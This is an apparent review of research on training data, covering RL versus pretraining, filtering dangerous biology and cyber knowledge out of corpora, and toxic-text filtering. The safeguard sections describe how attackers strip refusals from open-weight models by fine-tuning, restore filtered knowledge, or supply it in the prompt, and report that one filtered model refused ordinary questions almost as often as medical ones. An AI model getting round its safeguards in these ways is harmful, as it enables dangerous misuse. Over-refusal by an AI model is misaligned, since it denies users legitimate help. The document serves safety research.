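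A base model that can write 96% of a good solution must already have most of the skills involved. But the remaining 4% are decisions it would not have made, and each one changes everything written afterwards. When the researchers kept the same opening and used the RL-trained model's choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy was 18.4%, compared with 14.7% when they used the base model's own first choice, so RL had taught the model something about which choices to make. The mixed decoder also solved more problems than the RL-trained model at 256 attempts, 67.5% against 61.4%, so higher accuracy need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

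### Problems the base model did not solve

In the main reply to Yue and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained with RL for much longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the result as showing that prolonged RL made some problems solvable that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. As in most such experiments, though, nobody can rule out that the base model had already learned the skill from its corpus and rarely used it, unless they know exactly what the corpus contained.

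Abdulsalam and colleagues removed this uncertainty by inventing a language with 20 symbols and fixed rules for rewriting them. One rule lets the model replace "dff" with "b". They pretrained a small model only on chains of single rewrites, then gave it long strings and rewarded it for reducing each to the right symbol. Solving the hardest problems one rewrite at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

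The pretrained model solved none of the problems on the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several steps into one move. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one move, although the pretraining data contained no such move. The researchers knew every rule, so they could confirm that most of these shortcuts were valid.

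The test was repeated with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after fine-tuning it on single simplifications. The fine-tuned model rarely solved problems that were too long for its token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, using at least one valid shortcut each time. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required.

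These results show that RL can build procedures that the starting model practically never produces, although the model already had all the parts. The token limit also helped to create the gap, because it ruled out the slow method that the model had learned in pretraining. And a model that fails a problem 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a Gemma model solved none of the held-out problems in 64 attempts each, but according to the logs it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and RL can start from successes that rare.

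Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained chess models on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles with a single best move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move that had a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This explains how pass@1 could improve a lot while pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models.

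### Changing the data one stage at a time

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the conflicting results come from different kinds of problem. They generated arithmetic stories whose difficulty they could set by the number of operations, and trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of them. An answer counted only if every step was right. In three experiments they changed the data at one stage or the balance between stages:

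| What they varied | What they held fixed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The difficulty of the RL problems | Pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations | RL on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems harder than those in pretraining, by up to 42%. No RL set raised it on problems with 2 to 10. |
| The share of pretraining examples set in a second kind of story | The RL problems, half of them in the second kind of story | With a share of 0% or 0.1%, RL failed to carry skills over to the second kind of story. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. |
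| The split of compute between mid-training and RL | The base model and total compute | Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. |

The first experiment could reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues used ordinary mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers well, so RL had little to add at high k. Studies that report new abilities tend to use tasks that are rare in pretraining. On those tasks, RL helps if the problems are slightly beyond what the model can do reliably, because a model gives no correct answers to reward when problems are far too hard.

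In the second experiment, the examples of the new kind of story had only two operations each. RL could build long solutions from simple parts, but it needed some of those parts in the corpus. The 1% figure doesn't carry over to real models. Wikipedia makes up far less than 1% of Olmo 3's mix, and RL can presumably still use what a model learned from it. *Primitives and Paths* adds that the parts alone may not be enough. In its synthetic task, models that had learned the single skills still combined them unreliably, and RL improved them more if they had first trained on examples of the combination.

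The arrangement of the parts also matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining sets with about the same number of simplifying steps. The steps in the first set tended to follow one another, as they do in a solution, while those in the second were more scattered. RL found many more shortcuts after pretraining on the first set. Counting the relevant examples in each set would not have revealed this difference.

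Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, worked at a more realistic scale. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One learned only from a general corpus, and the others took 20% of their tokens from questions with worked answers. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same high-quality set of long solutions, and took the weakest and strongest through RL:

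| Worked answers in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 | not tested |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 | not tested |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | not tested |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The tests became harder after pretraining, so scores can be compared only within a column. Post-training did not close the gap between the models, and even with twice the fine-tuning data, the first model still scored below the weakest of the others. Variety in the data helped most in pretraining, while in fine-tuning the small, high-quality set did much better than the large one.

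The study is strong evidence that late training doesn't easily make up for a poor start, but weaker evidence that timing is the cause. The models that trained on worked answers early received about 200 billion tokens of them, on top of the fine-tuning that all the models shared. Doubling the fine-tuning set may not match that amount. The strongest model had also trained on the fine-tuning set during pretraining.

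Later studies support a close link between the stages. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could predict a model's score after RL from its pretraining loss L:

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here C_RL is the compute spent on RL, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A lower loss raised the first term, and more pretraining tokens raised g, so better-pretrained models scored higher and gained more from additional RL. However, the best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same link between pretraining and RL.

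*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to unfinished base models and found that it can be effective before they reach the Chinchilla ratio. RL's success depended mainly on the composition of the pretraining data and much less on model size, though the data contained more mathematics than a typical web corpus.

Developers can also use mid-training to prepare a model for RL. *OctoThinker* (2025) varied the mid-training data of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama models had responded poorly to RL, but according to Zhang, Neubig and Yue, structured reasoning data brought them close to the stronger Qwen models. A model can also generate its own mid-training data. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), before RL, models trained on their own solutions, which used a range of strategies. Their average pass@64 after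 RL was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% for models trained with RL alone.

Worked reasoning takes up tokens that could have covered more facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using an artificial world of 64 objects and 8 relations. Their small model could learn every fact individually, but only some of the facts appeared in chains of reasoning. They tested whether the model could use the other facts in a chain. A mixture of single facts and chains generally worked best. When the chains were longer, the best mixture had a larger share of single facts, which the researchers attribute partly to the space that long chains take up.

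### Code and mathematics

Many developers train models on code even when the models are not mainly for programming, partly because they expect it to improve reasoning. Each line of a program depends on earlier ones, and a computer can check the result. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier studies as finding consistent gains across tasks and model sizes. One careful comparison, cited in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), found that code in pretraining helped with mathematics and with translating sentences into formal expressions.

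More code isn't always better. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Higher shares were associated with better results on science questions and worse results on reasoning about physical objects. In 1-billion-parameter models, they were also associated with worse results on two tests of whether one text supports another, but slightly better results on a third. These findings are consistent with the earlier ones, because a model may benefit from some code but do worse when code crowds out descriptions of the everyday world. According to the study, results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

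Akter and colleagues report the clearest numbers for mathematics. Training on their large, varied set, which was 56% mathematics and 17% code, raised the base model's mathematics score from 47.2 to 75.6 and its code score from 40.9 to 49.9. After fine-tuning, the models that had trained on worked answers had their largest lead in science. Because the set also contained science and general reasoning, the experiment can't separate the effect of mathematics from that of training on step-by-step solutions.

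The same subjects can interfere with each other during RL. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), RL on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at programming. RL on code made a base model's output so rigid that the model often failed to answer other tasks in a usable format. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), by contrast, found that doing RL on mathematics first made later RL on code more stable.

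### Reinforcement-learning tasks are also data

Part of the dispute is about what counts as data. A developer who uses RL has to choose the problems, their difficulty and the program that checks the answers. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found that the quality of these problems matters more than their number. Training penalises correct programs when a test is faulty and rewards wrong ones when it is too easy. Zhang, Neubig and Yue advise developers to keep problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, a rule much like a quality filter. According to Epoch AI, the leading companies' spending on data also covers RL environments. Millidge defines better data as data closer to the tasks people care about, and by that definition much of the progress from post-training is also progress from data.

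The term "new ability" is just as flexible. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would solve any problem given enough attempts. So whether RL adds an ability or draws out an existing one depends on how many failed attempts count as being unable to do something. RL adds a great deal if the limit is 16 attempts, but it may add almost nothing if the limit is a million.

Both sides can accept this and still disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond its starting point on ordinary tasks. The clearest evidence that RL can teach new procedures comes from experiments with invented languages and circuits, while the best-known evidence against it comes from training runs that may have been too short. Settling the question would require a very long RL run on a large model whose training corpus is fully known. Developers also have to decide whether to put additional compute into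 pretraining or RL. The chess results suggest that the better choice shifts towards RL as total compute grows, provided that pretraining was good enough.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL is only a way of selecting text. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this by training a second model only on its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied the invalid steps in some of those answers. RL did better, which the researchers attribute to its use of failures, since this makes steps that are common in wrong answers less likely. A developer can choose the tasks for RL, but the model writes the text it learns from, and some of its methods may appear nowhere in the pretraining corpus. Leaving every complete example of a skill out of pretraining may therefore not prevent the model from learning it, if the corpus still contains the skill's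 parts and a later developer rewards the model for combining them.

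## Whether leaving out dangerous knowledge keeps a model from having it

To stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, a developer can remove the relevant text before training, or keep it and rely on refusals and monitoring.

Much of the text that a company might leave out is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful work. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same virology. A model trained on that material can help the researcher and refuse the attacker, and the training may also help it recognise dangerous requests. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, separate classifiers can also check every request and answer.

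Some argue for removing the text because these safeguards are weak. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. An attacker can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing, and nobody monitors how it is used. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to estimate the worst that others might do with it. After some further reinforcement learning, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

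Developers have also tried unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

### Training models without the dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested removing dangerous knowledge from the data by training several models from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on a filtered one. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford.

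The filter works in two stages. The first searches every document in the corpus for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on dual-use biology. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain dangerous material, so the filter can keep a page of health advice that happens to mention pathogens.

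The team compared two filters. The strong filter discards every document that contains two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining text the same way but uses the classifier on the mid-training text, where it removed 5.0% of the documents. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the compute that went into training a model.

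Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, about 80 per parameter. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions about dual-use biology and laboratory techniques. The questions are harmless in themselves, but a model that can answer them has probably learned some of the dangerous material too. The researchers used two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answers.

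The filtered models did no better than chance on cloze questions. Filtering had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for ruling out wrong options. The researchers found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on the same kind of biology papers that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned something from this but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, is a form of post-training that scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles made it wear off quickly, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

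Ten thousand steps is many more than earlier tests used, but a determined attacker could easily run that many. By the usual formula, the attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost roughly $30 at Olmo 3's base-training price per operation. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be the shortage of good training text. The WMDP papers and questions, which cover several fields, cost more than $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material would be harder to find and check.

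An attacker may be able to put the missing facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

Circuit breaking made up for this weakness because it also stopped models from using the abstract. Filtering and circuit breaking together protected the models better than either did alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

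The results cover factual knowledge in fairly small models with no training as assistants. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well against general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on a few specialised documents.

### Harmful text missed and harmless text lost

A filter can miss dangerous documents or remove harmless ones, and researchers measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous.

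Suppose a million documents include 1,000 dangerous ones, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones:

recall = 950 / 1,000 = 95%

precision = 950 / 10,940 ≈ 9%

Precision is low because dangerous documents are so rare that even a small error rate on the others produces far more false alarms than correct ones. A developer can raise precision by removing only the documents with the highest scores, but then more dangerous ones stay in the corpus. To compare classifiers with a single number, researchers often use the F1 score, which is high only if both measures are high:

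F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is only 0.16. The harmless documents that a filter removes also tend to be the ones closest to the dangerous subject, such as papers on vaccines or food safety, so the model loses related knowledge first.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data without harming the model's other capabilities. They found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

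They compared several kinds of classifier. Since they had no labelled documents, they tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless examples that a language model had written. A large model given written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.94.

The ranking changed when the team trained models on the filtered text. The small classifier worked well alone, but the filter stopped working when the large model was added as a second step. The resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons-related questions than one trained without a filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the invented examples. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's test score alone, and training models to check it is expensive.

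Filtering with the small classifier and a carefully chosen threshold lowered accuracy on the weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the 8.7 points that the model had above chance. The researchers found no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless abilities.

This effect is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance*. The tests may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and filtering also looked weaker on those in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and discarded about one document in twelve. The unfiltered Anthropic model also had so little knowledge of the subject that filtering could not remove much.

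### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove an entire page, even when only part of it is a problem. Suppose a developer wants to remove medicine from a corpus, and a 500-word page on descaling a kettle includes 20 words on how to treat a scald. The filter must either discard the other 480 words or let the medical advice through. Models do learn from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some of them quoted a little French, and the model picked up basic French.

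Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train would know too little about weapons for a test to show a difference. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, the most closely related field.

The researchers tried two methods. In loss masking, the medical words stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In token removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces them in the input. This hides the information more completely but leaves gaps in the text.

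Labelling every token is harder than labelling documents because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the words around it. The researchers used an existing tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

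Labelling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions. Its F1 was 0.89 on educational web pages.

The pair trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they varied the strictness of the filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology text. Token filtering therefore had higher precision at the same recall.

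To express the loss of medical knowledge in a single number, they compared each filtered model with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally well:

compute slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal gave one of more than 7,000-fold. At the Chinchilla ratio, this means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The smallest model in the study was larger than that, so the 7,000-fold figure probably relies on extrapolation, but the gap between the two methods is so large that this hardly affects the comparison.

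Both methods became more effective as the models grew. With more compute, an unfiltered model learns more medicine, while a filtered one gains little from the small amount of medical text left in its training data.

Loss on medical text is a somewhat unfair measure, because masking stops the models from learning to predict it. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned the largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Their scores on other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. When asked common health questions, models trained with token filtering gave correct answers at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

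The researchers next measured how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, and how well a developer could train the model to refuse medical questions. To measure the first, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the amount of text this took with the amount needed to undo RMU, a leading unlearning method.

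| Method | Text needed to restore medical knowledge, compared with unlearning | Behaviour after refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much | Refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones |
| Loss masking | 3 times as much | Refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model |
| Token removal | 13 times as much | Refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on ordinary ones |

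Document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*, has only a small advantage over unlearning in Rathi and Radford's study. O'Brien and colleagues looked at test answers after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, whereas Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to catch up completely. Filtering's advantage grew with model size, but with either method, larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining.

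The refusal results count against one objection to filtering, that a model must know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After token removal, the model could apparently distinguish words it had been trained on from words it had not, and it learned to refuse when given unfamiliar ones. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could teach them to refuse questions about medicine as a whole but would struggle to make them refuse one branch and discuss the rest.

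When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text. A large enough model will still learn the permitted subjects from what remains, but losing so much text makes it somewhat worse at everything.

### A less favourable result from OpenAI

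In the online discussion *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the agreement between *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's study, but found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He was probably referring to a comparison in Wallace and colleagues' paper on gpt-oss.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining text for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for an earlier model, o4-mini. The two models performed about equally well on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the cut had worked. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing and compared them. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, and the researchers concluded that filtering had brought no easy safety gains.

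The comparison is weak evidence against filtering in general. The two models differ in many ways besides their biology data, and any of these could hide an effect. Halving a dataset is also very different from removing it. If a fact appears in 40 documents, halving the data leaves about 20, which may be plenty for a model to learn it. A filter with 95% recall would leave about two. The noisy-label experiments also suggest that partial removal may do little, since a fairly small leak undid much of the benefit.

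The result still matters because gpt-oss, with about 120 billion parameters, is much larger than the models in the other studies. It suggests that the mild filtering a company might accept for commercial reasons can have no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues find this reassuring, because if halving the biology text did little harm to the model's abilities, an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more of it might gain little too. But they acknowledge that restoring the documents their filter removed could increase the model's abilities further.

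Only a controlled comparison on a large model could settle the question. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that little public research of this kind exists because it is expensive, and that nobody outside the companies that could afford it knows whether they do it. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety.

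### Hacking skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with almost 3 trillion parameters, and said it had deliberately weakened the model's ability to attack computer systems. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. It said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of what any model could do in this area.

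Moonshot compared the model with a version trained without these cuts, on an unpublished in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the scores of two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
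| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3. The uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released model scored 47.7 points higher, which is 83% of that gain. General training was evidently enough to produce most of the improvement in hacking.

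The case is weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with a great deal of additional post-training. The cuts could keep new material out of that post-training, but they could not remove what K3 had already learned. A model pretrained from scratch without the material might have ended up with less of the knowledge.

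Government tests suggest that the remaining ability is considerable. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed K3 well below the best models on cyber tasks. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a leading Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. The filtering therefore did not stop Moonshot from releasing a model that was better at hacking than any open-weight model AISI had tested before.

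Programming may be an especially hard subject to filter. Someone who understands how a program works already understands much of how it can fail, and much of the knowledge needed to repair a flaw also helps to exploit it. AI developers are also unlikely to give up their models' programming ability, because it is one of the main reasons customers pay for them.

### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more critical of his own paper, writing that it was too optimistic and should have put more weight on how attackers could get around filtering. He argued that filtering stops a model from learning the material in pretraining but is not enough to make an open-weight model safe, because anyone can fine-tune the model on the missing text or put that text in the prompt.

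*Deep Ignorance* had already reported both weaknesses, so the main change is in how serious O'Brien thinks they are. In 2025 he reasoned that an attacker who could find dangerous text with a search tool could simply read it and wouldn't need the model. This made sense for chatbots that mostly answered questions. Agents now carry out long tasks on their own, and O'Brien notes that they help him enormously with programming even though he knows how to program. An attacker who already has the documents could benefit in the same way, since an agent can apply them to a problem, find mistakes and keep working.

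OpenAI's experiments give some support to this concern. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to maximize its scores on biology tests, most of the improvement came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The cost of good training text remains a real barrier for a lone amateur. It is less of a barrier to a group with money and expertise. Only one such group has to succeed, because it can publish the retrained model for anyone to download, and the original developer cannot withdraw or update it. O'Brien expects strict filtering to help for a while and then fail as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that prevent a model from learning or using the dangerous material even when an attacker supplies it. No such method yet exists,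 and the combined attack in *Deep Ignorance* defeated every defence the team tried.

An attacker has fewer ways to restore the knowledge to a model that stays on the company's computers, because the company controls fine-tuning and can check what the model reads and writes. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to approved researchers. The company would not have to pretrain twice, because it could teach the missing subject to a copy of the filtered model. This would take much less compute than a full training run but could still be expensive for an attacker.

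### Reconstructing what the filter removed

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge. In the discussion of *Deep Ignorance* on O'Brien's page, one commenter argued that a model that knew nothing about a weapon could still design it if a user described what the device should do without naming it. The model would need only general scientific knowledge and the ability to reason. Removing those would make it useless for almost everything else.

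The commenter also argued that this might be easier than true invention, because a corpus without direct instructions still contains the "shadows" of those instructions, such as textbook physics, accounts of related experiments, news reports and fiction. A model could piece the answer together from these. Another commenter wrote more bluntly that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very smart.

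The experiments on filtering do little to test this objection. Their models were small and answered questions directly, without long reasoning, so it is not surprising that they failed to reconstruct anything. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the benefits of filtering may grow with model size only up to a point. Beyond that point, a model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from text in the prompt. They call for experiments with models of more than 7 billion parameters.

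Whether a model can reconstruct missing knowledge probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Many facts in biology come from experiments, and reasoning alone can't reveal which of several similar procedures works if nobody has written down the result. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that filtering suits precise facts that appear in only a few documents. A model can't easily recover such facts once a filter removes those documents.

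Hacking is closer to a skill. A model that can program can practice attacks on a test system, and reinforcement learning can reward the ones that work. The experiments with invented languages and logic circuits showed that such training can teach a model procedures that appear nowhere in the corpus, provided that it has already learned the parts. K3.1 Pro's high score fits this pattern, although what K3 had already learned in pretraining could also explain it.

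Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be worth doing even if large models could reconstruct the missing knowledge. A model that has learned a dangerous procedure can output it in a sentence, while one that has to reconstruct it must reason at length or search for information. The extra text gives a monitoring system more chances to detect what the user wants. Open-weight models lose this advantage because an attacker can run them on a private computer without monitoring.

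## Whether text about bad behaviour makes models behave badly

Developers remove dangerous biology from a corpus to limit what a model can learn, but they usually remove insults or stories about murderous robots to change how it behaves. A model can recognise a behaviour without showing it. For example, a model that moderates a forum needs to recognise racist jokes but may never tell one. Researchers therefore test separately whether a model can identify a behaviour and how often it shows that behaviour.

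### Filtering toxic language

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. They identified toxic text with Perspective, a classifier trained on forum comments, which scores a document from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. They removed every document above a chosen score and trained a new model on the rest.

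Stricter filters made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it. Scores on question-answering tests that had nothing to do with toxicity mostly fell too. These are the results for C4, a cleaned sample of Common Crawl:

| Documents removed | Share of the corpus left | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
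| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.7% |

Some of the decline may come from having less text. But removing the least toxic 8% of documents raised the average score (last row), which suggests that the decline also has another cause. That filter also gave the best toxicity recognition on every test.

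Toxic text can be of high quality. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile but ranked near the top for predicted quality, behind Wikipedia. Removing them cut the model's toxic output by 6.2% but its ability to recognise toxic text by only 1.3%. Quality filters increased toxic output, so they may counteract a separate toxicity filter in the same pipeline.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

These experiments measured toxic output before any post-training, but most people use models that have been post-trained. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove later. The team trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point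 steps, with two training runs at each step.

The untreated model became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in its training data rose, up to 20%. The researchers then applied steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. They then shifted the output of the 30 heads where this worked best away from the direction associated with toxicity. A bigger shift removes more toxicity but also damages the model's general ability, which they measured by its loss on ordinary web text.

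| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

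With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic and had lower loss than the C4 model with medium steering. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

The proposed mechanism is that a network with more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in must let their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

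E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, rare patterns overlapped most with other patterns, and the overlap fell sharply as they became more common in the training data.

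The researchers measured this overlap only in the tiny network. Their evidence for Olmo-1B is indirect, in that classifiers detected toxicity from the 4chan model's heads about one percentage point more accurately on average.

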